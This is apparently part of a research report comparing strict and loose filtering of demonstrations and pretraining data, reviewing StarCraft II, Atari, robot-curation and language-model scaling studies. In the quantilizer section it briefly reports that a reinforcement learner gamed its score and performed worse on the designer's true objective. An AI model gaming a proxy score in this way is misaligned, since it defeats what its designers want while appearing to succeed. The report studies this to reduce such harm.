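*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared demonstrations from RoboMimic's "better" and "worse" operators on the simulated nut task. Policies trained on the worse operators' demonstrations needed 1.55 times as many to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds. Most of the difference was due to slowness, and the ratio fell to 1.11 with a limit of 100 seconds. If the values add up when the groups are mixed, a collection drawn equally from both is worth 82% to 95% as much as one of the same size from the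 better operators alone. Discarding the worse half would reduce that to 50%.

Belkhale and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two groups on the same task, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Differences in the policies or the time limits may be responsible. The loss in performance from weak demonstrators evidently depends on the setup as well as on the demonstrators.

*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), a study of physical robots, found no benefit from filtering. On its hardest task, picking up an object and placing it, cloning all the runs scored 0.82, the top 70% scored 0.79 and the top 50% scored 0.72. On three easier tasks, cloning the top 90% also scored slightly lower than cloning all the runs. The differences are small compared with the spread of the results. About 90% of the runs on the easier tasks had succeeded, so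 a filter had few bad runs to remove.

A small change to the toy model shows how much shared skills could matter. Suppose a training method could learn a tenth as much from each discarded demonstration as from a kept one, without copying its mistakes. Keeping 1% of 1,000 would then be like having 109 demonstrations instead of ten, and net performance would rise from −0.50 to 1.71. Plain filtering can't do this, but a policy that trains on all the demonstrations and learns to tell good runs from bad ones might. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared such a method with filtered cloning on simulated robots. On data of mixed quality, the method averaged 67.0 and filtered cloning averaged 59.7. On data that already included many expert runs, filtered cloning was slightly ahead, by 104.3 to 102.9.

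## Experiments with game players, robots and simulated control

The clearest test of filtering human demonstrations comes from StarCraft II. Mathieu and colleagues trained the same network on three versions of their dataset and counted how often each policy beat the game's "very hard" bot, the strongest built-in opponent without unfair advantages. They filtered by the players' ladder ratings, which run from 0 to about 7000, and treated each side of a game as a separate episode.

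| Demonstrations kept | Episodes | Share of the pool | Games won against the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 100% | 84% |
| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 2.3% | 65% |
| Players rated above 6000, winning side only | 32,447 | 1.2% | 51% |

Keeping only the best players made the policy worse, and keeping only their wins made it worse still, leaving it about as strong as the bot. By the formulas given earlier, the 2.3% filter also uses 3.8 nats of divergence budget and permits up to 43 times the harm.

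To measure the effect of the amount of data alone, Mathieu and colleagues trained on subsets of various sizes without raising the rating cutoff. A tenth of the episodes, about 278,000, gave a win rate close to the best, but smaller subsets did significantly worse. The cutoff at 6000 left less than a quarter of that number. The researchers blame the shortage of episodes for filtering's poor results, which is plausible given the task. The policy had to play each of the game's three races against each of the three on ten maps, which makes 90 combinations. If the episodes were evenly spread, each combination would have about 31,000 in the full dataset and only 720 above the cutoff.

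Having fewer games also means training on each one more often. The standard training run used 10 billion observations, about three passes over the full dataset. A run of that length on only the games above 6000 would go through each game more than 100 times, and the researchers found that small datasets led to overfitting.

However, the comparison between random and filtered subsets is inexact. The runs on random subsets used a smaller batch size and a higher learning rate, and for these runs the researchers reported the best win rate during training instead of the final one. In a separate test, the difference in batch size alone moved the win rate from 79% to 84%.

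Keeping only the wins seems especially wasteful. The ladder matches players of similar rating, so the winner of a game is often not much better than the loser. The filter halved the data and probably improved its quality only slightly. It also removed the games in which a strong player struggled in a losing position.

The games above 6000 did contain something useful, since a policy trained on the full dataset and then on top-rated wins beat the bot 89% of the time. But their advantage for training a policy to beat it was probably small. We calculate that if the rating measured quality accurately, a 2.3% filter on a pool this large would do worse than no filter in the toy model only if d were above about 500,000. The loss from training on a random tenth of the data would then be 0.9 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with a win rate close to the best. So either performance falls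 faster in small datasets than the model assumes, or games by players above 6000 show little about beating this bot that games by players above 3500 don't.

The study has other limits. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model per setting, and they compared the filters against a single opponent. The pool already contained only the top 22% of players. The results show that narrowing it further to less than 1% of all the recorded games was too strict, but they don't show whether the first cut helped. It may well have, because weaker players have more bad habits to remove.

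### Carey's quantilizers

Mathieu and colleagues wanted a strong player and had no reason to measure harm. Carey measured it because the score in each of his three tasks leaves out something the designer cares about. Besides the pinball game and the hopping robot described earlier, he used Mountain Car, in which a car sits in a valley between two hills. The score is how far to the right the car is, but the designer wants it to reach the goal quickly.

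In all three tasks, a reinforcement learner gamed the score and achieved worse true performance than the quantilizers. Plain imitation was harder for the quantilizers to outperform.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Left by a 12.5% filter | Left by a 1% filter | Quantilizers compared with imitating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,835 | 479 | 38 | Much better at 1%, similar at larger fractions |
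| Mountain Car | 901 | 113 | 9 | Somewhat worse |
| Video pinball | 380 | 48 | 4 | Somewhat worse |

The table shows two small fractions because the paper is inconsistent about which ones Carey tested. The methods section gives a range of 12.5% to 50%, while the caption of the results figure lists 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, with five training runs each. The discussion of the results also mentions a 1% quantilizer, so the caption is probably right.

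The 1% filter succeeded only in the task with the most data, as one would expect if scarcity were the problem. But the three tasks also differ in their controls, demonstrators and scores, and the pinball policy used a much larger network, so the results can't establish that scarcity was the cause. The hopping robot also had an advantage unrelated to the amount of data. Leaning forward correlated with better performance in the human demonstrations, so a filter that kept the runs with the most lean also tended to keep good runs.

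The learned policies' scores help distinguish the possible causes. In Mountain Car, the policies scored higher as the filter became stricter, so behavior cloning reproduced at least some of what the filter selected for. True performance still didn't improve, which suggests that the score was flawed, whether or not there was also too little data. In pinball, stricter filters produced no clear trend even in the score, as would be expected if the policies failed to learn from the kept games.

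A second study of the same pinball recordings supports this explanation. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) trained separate policies on all 380 games, the top half and the top 5%. The best policy came from the top 5% (19 games) and averaged 21,715 points, below the 22,622 averaged by an agent that pressed buttons at random. If cloning can't produce a competent pinball player from any part of this dataset, Carey's pinball result is weak evidence about filtering. This is unfortunate, since pinball was the only one of his tasks in which the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee.

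Carey and a student volunteer recorded the hopping robot's 3,835 runs in about four hours, so the top 1% amounts to a few minutes of play. That was enough for the robot to succeed, perhaps because its network, with two layers of 20 units, had few parameters to fit. However, the system didn't sample its actions as a quantilizer does. People could only push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all, but the system averaged the movements that the network predicted. It could therefore push a joint at a third of full strength, which no demonstrator did, and the safety bound doesn't cover such actions.

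A better test of scarcity would vary the number of demonstrations within one task. For example, Carey could have drawn 380 of the hopping runs at random and checked whether the 1% quantilizer still beat imitation with only four runs to learn from.

### The same game, with opposite results

The Atari game Q\*bert comes close to such a test, because two studies filtered recordings of it and got opposite results. Kanervisto and colleagues had 1,136 games played by human volunteers. Cloning all of them gave a policy barely better than random play. Cloning the top 5%, or 57 games, gave more than 20% of the human score, defined as the average score of those 57 games. Performance dropped sharply when they cloned only the best one, two or three games. As in the toy model, the best fraction they tried was small but not the smallest.

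They conclude that even a very small amount of high-quality data can produce a comparatively good agent. Their other examples are less convincing because cloning hardly works in them, and two games may then seem as good as hundreds. In Space Invaders, a policy cloned from the best two games scored 193 and one cloned from all 905 scored 190, but random play scores 159 and the human score is 1,776. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best two games gave 515 and all 667 gave 774, against a human score of about 12,900.

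The second study of Q\*bert used recordings of a reinforcement learner. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which mainly presents a different method, includes one of the most thorough tests of percentile behavior cloning. It compares the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of the recorded time steps, ranked by the total reward of the run they belong to. The table gives the results for four Atari games and for simulated robots that run, hop, walk or reach for a target. (The robot figures are averages of the published scores over the four tasks.)

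| Data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, recordings from throughout an agent's training | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
| Simulated robots, recordings of one mediocre policy | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Q\*bert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

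A score of 100 means expert performance for the robots and a professional player's performance for the Atari games. In Q\*bert, keeping the top 10% cut the score from 17.3 to 6.6. That filter left 50,000 steps, whereas the top 5% of the human games contained 614,193 frames. Atari agents usually act only once every few frames, but the set kept from the human games was still several times larger. The demonstrators and the networks also differed, so the size of the kept set is only a likely explanation.

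In the robot experiments, filtering helped more when the recordings varied more in quality. Recordings from throughout an agent's training include its poor early attempts, and keeping only the top 10% nearly tripled the average score. For the running robot, the score rose from 4.3 to 40.8. Filtering made almost no difference with recordings of a single mediocre policy, which are all of similar quality.

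*Decision Transformer* attributes the failure on Atari to a shortage of data, because the researchers used only 1% of the available recordings, or 500,000 steps. It describes data as plentiful on the robot benchmark, but the robot recordings on which strict filtering worked best contained only about 25,000 to 400,000 steps per task, fewer than the Atari games had. The robot data was plentiful only relative to what the policy had to learn. The Atari policies had to interpret images, while the robot policies received a short list of joint positions and speeds.

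A small puzzle in the same paper measures estimation error almost directly. The agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third. The researchers recorded an agent that moved at random, which succeeds 3.1% of the time, and cloned only the successful runs. Q_p therefore succeeds every time, so any failure of the learned policy is a departure from Q_p. With 1,000 recorded runs, of which about 31 would have succeeded, the policy succeeded 69.9% of the time. With 10,000 runs and about 310 successes, it succeeded 95.1% of the time. Cloning all the runs gave success rates of 1.4% and 1.6%, respectively.

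Ten times as many successes reduced the failure rate from 30.1% to 4.9%. If the failure rate follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.79, between the theoretical rates of 0.5 and 1. This assumes that success depends on the agent's choices and not on a lucky starting position. The experiment also shows that little data is enough when the task is simple and almost all the demonstrators are bad.

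### Expert data hidden in noise

In *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, Grigsby and Qi (2021) studied how much bad data a filter can handle. They recorded reinforcement learners at many stages of training on simulated robots, sorted the recordings into five tiers of performance, and mixed them in different proportions. The noisiest mixture that still included expert data had 100,000 expert steps out of nearly 7 million. Steps from the two worst tiers outnumbered the expert steps 65 to 1.

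In a walking-robot task, plain cloning scored 795 out of 1,000 with data from the top two tiers and 69 with the noisiest mixture. Filtering raised the score on the noisiest mixture to 502. Most steps in each training batch failed the filter, so the network learned from only a few examples at a time. When Grigsby and Qi changed the sampling to favor steps likely to pass, the score reached 828, higher than plain cloning achieved with good data. They found that 100,000 expert steps were typically enough to train a successful policy, but that those steps were difficult to find.

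Their filter differs from the one studied so far in two respects. It selects single actions, keeping those that a second network rates as better than the policy's own choice, so the permitted harm can compound from step to step. The second network also trains on all the data, including the steps the policy never imitates, so bad data can be useful. On a difficult reaching task, the filtered policy scored 451 with data from the top two tiers and 947 with the noisiest mixture, although the first figure varied widely between training runs. Examples of failure probably help the second network identify good actions.

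Selecting single actions can also work when there are no good runs to keep. In one dataset, every recording came from a policy that averaged less than 400. The filtered walking policy scored 467 on this data, or 538 with the improved sampling, by combining good actions from different runs. A filter on whole runs could not have done this, because even a perfect imitator of the kept runs does no better on average than they do.

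### Curating robot demonstrations

Noise this extreme is rare in recordings of physical robots, because failed or random movements can damage equipment. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, the physical-robot study that found no benefit from filtering, used recordings of a robot following a carefully written script. The table gives the study's full results for its hardest task, placing a glass lid on a chopping board.

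| Runs kept | Number of runs | Score (± standard deviation across test runs) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 616 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |
| Top 90% | 548 | 0.789 ± 0.204 |
| Top 70% | 426 | 0.789 ± 0.290 |
| Top 50% | 304 | 0.723 ± 0.217 |

The researchers tested each filtered policy only 12 times. The largest difference, between using all the runs and using the top half, is about 1.4 standard errors, so these results don't prove that filtering did harm. Still, filtering brought no gain, even though only about half of the recorded attempts at this task had completed it. The failed attempts evidently did the policy no harm, perhaps because it still learned shared skills from them, such as gripping the lid.

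Filtering did much better in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), which studied demonstrations that used different strategies. A person may succeed with a technique that a robot can't copy reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. All of the demonstrations were successful, so the researchers couldn't use the outcome to tell good ones from bad. Their method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on the full set, runs it, and trains a small classifier to tell the policy's successful runs from its failures. It then discards the demonstrations that look more like the failures.

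Demo-SCORE was tested on the simulated nut task with six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations, each containing 200 to 600 in total. It discarded between 16% and 67% of them, and the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. On four tasks with a physical two-armed robot, each starting with 40 to 120 demonstrations, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, measured over 30 trials. A fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, had 224 demonstrations. The policy trained on all of them never completed the task, while the policy trained on the filtered set completed it 20% of the time.

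Having so few demonstrations can only have hurt the filtered policies, so these large gains must come from the choice of demonstrations. The method requires someone to run the first policy and record whether it succeeds, but fewer than 100 runs were enough to reach 92% on the nut task. For most of the tasks, the researchers deliberately collected or scripted a mixture of strategies, which gave the filter something clear to remove. They recommend the method for the final stage of training and not for pretraining, where a wider range of situations may help.

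Agia, Sinha and colleagues (*CUPID*, 2025) also use the policy's own results to rank demonstrations. They estimate how much the policy's expected performance would change if a demonstration counted slightly more in training, and keep those with the most positive effect. On the RoboMimic benchmark, they report that training on less than 33% of the data, chosen this way, can produce state-of-the-art policies. They also found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes does worse than choosing at random.

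Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested several ranking methods in *CuraEval*, using RoboMimic's can and nut tasks, each with 300 successful demonstrations from six operators of varying skill. They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the demonstrations and compared each resulting policy with one trained on a random subset of the same size and one trained on all the demonstrations. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that no ranking method significantly outperformed training on the full dataset on either task.

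Their own version of the *CUPID* method reached 62.8% on the nut task when it kept 25% of the demonstrations, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter and 79.7% for the full dataset. The method's rankings were also unstable. Three rankings based on separately trained policies had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31 with one another. When it kept 75% of the demonstrations, the method reached 82.0%, but its lead over the full dataset could be due to chance. Mild filtering could therefore still produce modest gains.

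*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* proposes ranking demonstrations by a score based on the frequencies present in the robot's movement. But Xu and colleagues prove that this score depends only on how long the demonstration lasts and how far the robot's hand is from the origin of the coordinate system. Shuffling the recorded positions into a random order would not change it. On the nut task, ranking by this score was almost identical to ranking by duration, with a correlation of 0.999.

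They also show how easily a gain can appear by accident. At first they tested policies 50 times at each of several points during training and reported the best result. Keeping only the shortest 75% of the nut demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version of the same policies, 200 times each, success was 80.5% with the full dataset and 79.5% with the filtered one. With 50 trials, the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds 80% of the time is typically off by about 6 points, and picking the highest of many such measurements favors lucky ones. Other studies also report the best result during training, so some published gains from filtering may be partly due to luck.

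### What separates the wins from the losses

The random subsets in *CuraEval* make it possible to split the effect of a filter in two. The difference between the full dataset and a random subset is the cost of having less data. The difference between that subset and the filtered one is the benefit of choosing well. The table does this for the simplest ranking, which keeps the shortest demonstrations. (All changes are in percentage points of success.)

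| Task | Fraction kept | Effect of having less data | Effect of choosing the shortest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 75% | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| Can | 50% | +0.3 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Can | 25% | −2.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Nut | 75% | −3.4 | +4.2 | +0.8 |
| Nut | 50% | −9.0 | +5.8 | −3.2 |
| Nut | 25% | −17.2 | +0.5 | −16.7 |

The two tasks have the same number of demonstrations and the same range of operator skill, but discarding three-quarters of the demonstrations at random lowers the success rate by 2 points on the can task and 17 on the nut task. Fitting a nut over a peg requires more precision than moving a can, so the policy needs more examples. The rise in the failure rate on the nut task corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44, close to the theoretical rate for demonstrators who make random choices.

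Task difficulty had a similar effect when Kanervisto and colleagues trained policies to imitate three people playing the shooting game Doom. In a scenario where the player only has to collect medical kits in a small maze, one player's games gave a slightly better policy than all three players' games combined. In a scenario with many kinds of enemies and weapons, the combined games gave a better policy than any one player's. The researchers attribute this to the second scenario being more complex.

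Oddly, choosing the shortest quarter of the nut demonstrations brought almost no benefit, even though 60 of the 75 it kept came from the most skilled operators. Those 75 averaged 159 time steps, compared with 269 for the whole collection. The filter may have improved quality, but it kept only about 15% of the recorded steps, whereas a random quarter of the demonstrations would contain roughly 25%.

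In many games the reverse happens, because good players survive longer. The top 5% of the human Q\*bert games contained 18% of the recorded frames. Extra frames are less useful than extra games, but they partly make up for the games a strict filter discards. An engineer should therefore check both how many steps and how many demonstrations a filter leaves.

Choosing among demonstrations helps more when they differ more in what a policy can learn from them, and scores don't always reveal those differences. In the medical-kit scenario, all three Doom players got the maximum score in every game, yet the policies cloned from each player's games averaged between 4 and 11 points, apparently because the players had different styles. A filter based on score could not have identified the best player to imitate. Demo-SCORE can detect such differences because it measures how well the robot performs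 when it copies a technique. This may partly explain why it succeeded on the nut task, where ranking by length did not. The other reason is probably that Chen and colleagues mixed in scripted strategies very different from the human one, while the operators in *CuraEval* varied in more ordinary ways.

The size of the original pool matters only because it affects how many demonstrations remain after filtering, and the number needed varies enormously. About 31 successful runs were enough to solve the key puzzle most of the time, while 65,000 episodes were too few for StarCraft II. With ten times as many recorded games, the same cutoff at 6000 would have left about 650,000 episodes, more than twice the size of the random subset that came close to the best result. The strict filter might then have given the best result.

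## Scaling studies of filtered pretraining data

The largest experiments on strict filtering use text instead of games or robots. Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of mostly human writing. This is behavior cloning, where the text so far is the situation, the writer's next token is the action, and each document is a demonstration.

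Pretraining text comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers usually discard most of the archive. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), the DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps about 1% of it, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A filter that strict could make a harmful kind of document up to 100 times as common in the kept set as on the web.

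Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressively filtering low-quality sources such as Common Crawl could make a GPT-like model worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao suggests this happens because the quality score is only a proxy, and selecting strongly for a proxy harms the true objective. Later studies suggest that strict filters also do harm by leaving so little text that the model has to train on it many times.

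### What a repeated example is worth

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, called this problem the quality-quantity tradeoff. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million captioned images from the web. A popular filter keeps the roughly 10% of pairs whose captions fit best. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, average accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with the filtered set than with the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, the whole pool gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each example about 35 times.

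To predict where such reversals occur, Goyal and colleagues start from a standard formula for the error y after n examples,

y = a·n^b + d,

where d is error that no amount of data removes and b is a negative number. The size of b measures the data's utility, because each new example lowers the removable part of the error by a fraction |b|/n. They then assume that utility decays each time the model sees the same data again. In epoch k (the k-th full pass over a dataset), it is

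b_k = b·(1/2)^((k−1)/τ),

where the half-life τ is the number of epochs it takes for utility to halve. Writing n_j for the number of examples seen by the end of epoch j, the error after k epochs is

y_k = a·n_1^(b_1) · (n_2/n_1)^(b_2) · … · (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k) + d.

The researchers divided the best 40% of the pool into four buckets by quality and fitted b and τ separately for each. The best bucket started with b = −0.18 and the worst with b = −0.10. After four epochs, the best bucket's utility had dropped below the worst bucket's starting level. A half-life of about 4.7 epochs would produce that crossing. For simplicity, this report's table uses that value for both buckets.

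| Epoch | Utility of the best bucket | Utility of the worst bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.075 | 0.041 |

Suppose an engineer has only these two buckets, of equal size, and a fixed number of passes to divide between them. Each pass should go to whichever bucket has more utility left. With four passes, all should go to the best bucket. With ten, the best bucket should get seven and the worst three, and with twenty, they should get twelve and eight. The best bucket always gets about four more passes than the worst, so as the number of passes grows, its share falls toward one half, which is equivalent to not filtering.

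Real low-quality buckets would get somewhat less than this. Goyal and colleagues found that these buckets had shorter half-lives and interpret this as a sign of less varied data. The fitted curves still show the same trend. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, keeping the top 10% was best for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The researchers computed these curves from the separate buckets and checked them against models trained on the combinations.

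For language models, the standard result on repetition comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarize it as follows: up to about four epochs, repeated text is nearly as good as new text, meaningful gains continue to about 16 epochs, and they end at around 40. The formula behind this counts D tokens read r times as

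D·(1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

tokens of new text, where r₁ is a constant fitted to experiments. In the words of *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the process continues until "further repeats add essentially nothing".

Setting r₁ to 15 roughly reproduces the pattern. This value and the calculations that follow are this report's own illustrations. Four epochs are then equivalent to 3.7 epochs of new text, ten to 7.8, and forty to 14.9, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16. So if a filter keeps 1% of a pool, unlimited training on the kept set is equivalent to at most 16% of one pass over the whole pool. If the filter keeps 10%, the ceiling is 1.6 passes. But the engineer could also repeat the unfiltered pool, which has a ceiling of 16 passes. With unlimited training on both, the kept set is worth a fraction p of the pool, just as pn demonstrations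 are a fraction p of n.

Sedova and colleagues tested how strict a filter should be when good text is scarce. They trained models with 100 million parameters on mixtures of unfiltered web text and a band of high-scoring documents. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the lowest loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles. A narrower band, from the 95th to the 99th percentile, was best until about 5 billion tokens of training, after which the broader band did better.

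### Ten epochs of the best tenth

Filtering can improve results even when the remaining data is repeated. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which consists of the top 10% of RefinedWeb's documents as ranked by a classifier. At every budget tested, ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one epoch on RefinedWeb.

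When Fang and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters for 252 billion tokens, one pass through DCLM-Baseline text gave an average score of 0.550 on 22 tasks. Ten passes through a tenth as much text reduced the score to 0.489. Doubling the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorization, raised it to 0.523. They suggest increasing weight decay by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of passes.

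With r₁ = 15, ten epochs on a tenth of the text provide 78% as much effective data as one epoch on all of it. Higher quality can easily make up for the loss of about a fifth. Fang and colleagues expect the comparison to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, because the choice would then be between repeating the filtered set many times and repeating the larger one a few times. They saw signs of this in their own runs, where repeating a filtered set with too few distinct tokens for the size of the model gave worse results than a single epoch of RefinedWeb.

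### What quality classifiers select

These comparisons all assume that the score measures quality. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined the most common kind of text filter in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. An engineer trains a classifier to tell a small, trusted reference set from ordinary web text, then keeps the web documents it rates most like the reference set. The researchers always kept enough text to avoid repetition, so their experiments isolate the effect of quality.

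Stricter filters generally improved accuracy on a test of science questions, but when the filter used mathematical web pages as its reference set, accuracy dropped at the strictest settings. The researchers also measured each model's prediction loss on the reference set itself. With most reference sets, moderate filtering reduced this loss but strict filtering raised it again. For two of these sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

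This happens because an ideal classifier ranks documents by how much more probable they are in the reference set than on the web. A document can therefore score high by being very unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not typical of the reference set. So a stricter filter moves the distribution further from the pool, but not necessarily toward the text that the engineer wanted to imitate.

Nait Saada and colleagues made a large reference set from the top 20% of the web text. A model trained directly on this set had a test accuracy of 50.1%. They then used the same set to train a new classifier, and a second model trained on the top 1% of the classifier's selections had an accuracy of 53.8%. They conclude that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data at scale, and they advise against trying to isolate a tiny "golden" subset.

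Another of their results supports that advice. With one classifier, models trained on documents of average quality predicted the top 5% of documents better than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the average documents may be more diverse. The same classifier also favored short documents, because its reference set happened to contain short texts.

Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear relationship between the amount of compute and the best fraction of the data to keep. Even their strictest filter left enough text to train on without repeating any, so this result doesn't contradict Goyal and colleagues, whose explanation relies on repetition.

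Which documents are best also depends on what the model is for. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that web documents from a middle quality tier, filtered for timeliness, gave better results in reasoning and coding than unfiltered documents from the top tier. Demonstrations have a similar problem when one rating summarizes several skills. A StarCraft player with a mediocre rating may be excellent at defending against early attacks, and filtering by rating would discard that player's games.

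### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a language model needs filtered data. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares of the sample that the filters kept.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left | Harm multiplier (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
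| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 2.0 |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves a lot | 45.3% | 304 million | 2.2 |
| English | Documents that don't appear to be in English | 28.2% | 189 million | 3.5 |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, and documents that fail similar checks | 13% | 87 million | 7.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-scoring documents from RefinedWeb | 2.1% | 14 million | 48 |

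They trained models of 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each dataset, until more epochs stopped helping or they reached their compute limit. They measured the average prediction loss on three collections of cleaner text: filtered web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbook-style writing. They scored each dataset by the lowest loss achieved with any combination of model size and training length.

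With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The largest model trained on the unfiltered pool had the lowest loss overall, 3.37. The smallest model was still improving after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs, but it showed no sign of ever doing better with the pool than with the four looser filters.

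Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb filter had left. Training on the pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. This addresses the objection that 14 million tokens are far too few for a model with a billion parameters, which would make the first comparison unfair to DCLM-Baseline.

They also added junk to the training data. Some of it was random strings of letters, and some was real web documents with the words shuffled. Small models did worse with the junk than without it, but the gap closed as models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris",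 so a large enough model can learn something from it.

The paper uses a simple mathematical model to explain why size matters. In the model, a linear network has to learn several tasks whose inputs are completely distinct. If the network's rank (the number of independent patterns it can represent) is at least the number of tasks, it can learn all of them without interference. If the rank is lower, the tasks interfere with each other and some error remains however much data there is. Bad text is harmless in this model if the network can distinguish it as a separate task and has enough rank to learn it along with the others.

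A larger pool postponed the point where filtering stops helping. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb after roughly one epoch when the pool had 670 million tokens, three epochs when it had 2 billion, and ten epochs when it had 10 billion. In total training tokens, this point rose from about 0.7 billion to 100 billion. With the 80-million-parameter model and the 10-billion-token pool, the researchers predict that the unfiltered pool never overtakes RefinedWeb.

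They extrapolated these crossing points to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens. The unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate of the compute in the largest pretraining runs. They obtained nearly the same figure in two ways. One assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, which implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and some 42 epochs of training. The other assumed four epochs, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. (The model sizes are calculated here from the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token.)

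The projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, so it could easily be off by a large factor. Large crawls also contain many more duplicates than small random samples. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes an English collection from Common Crawl that shrank from 15 trillion tokens to 3.7 trillion after near-duplicates were removed. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't expect it to change their general conclusion. They also say filtering will remain important when compute is the bottleneck, which they estimate is true of the whole web today.

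### More data and more compute have opposite effects

More demonstrations favor a stricter filter in the toy model of the best fraction, while more compute favors a looser one in the studies by Goyal and by Mohri and their colleagues. These findings can both be true because data and compute are different quantities, and the pool-size experiment shows both trends. Its crossing points imply that, for a 1-billion-parameter model with a budget of 10 billion training tokens, the unfiltered pool performs better than RefinedWeb if the pool has 670 million or 2 billion tokens, but worse if it has 10 billion. A larger budget would reverse the result for the 10-billion-token pool.

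The toy model assumed enough training to learn everything the kept set has to teach. It can include a limit on compute as well. Suppose training draws B demonstrations at random from the K = pn in the kept set, with repeats allowed, and only different demonstrations count. On average, the learner sees about

K(1 − e^(−B/K))

different ones. Using this number in place of pn gives the best fractions in the table (calculated here, with d = 100 as before).

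| Demonstrations shown in training, counting repeats | Best fraction, n = 1,000 | Best fraction, n = 10,000 | Best fraction, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5% | 0.58% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 8% | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| Unlimited | 11% | 1.9% | 0.28% |

The best filter becomes looser with more training on a fixed collection (columns) and stricter with more demonstrations at a fixed training budget (rows). A learner with a small budget can't get through a large kept set, so it loses little if the filter discards more.

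*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repeats falls as models grow if the amount of data is fixed, but rises if the data grows in proportion to the model. An engineer who tunes a filter on a small model should therefore use the same ratio of data to model size as in the final run.

With unlimited training, the best choice in the toy model is still to keep at most 11% of the demonstrations in these examples, whereas Mohri and colleagues find that keeping everything is best. In the toy model, weak demonstrations by assumption always pull the policy toward the average, however large the network is. In the text experiments, a large network could learn from weak documents without becoming worse at predicting good ones.

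### From documents to demonstrations

Limited compute is one of the main reasons to filter pretraining data strictly, but it is seldom the bottleneck with recorded demonstrations. A collection of a few hundred robot runs is small enough to train on many times. Whether to filter demonstrations depends instead on whether the bad ones do harm that a larger network and longer training can't undo.

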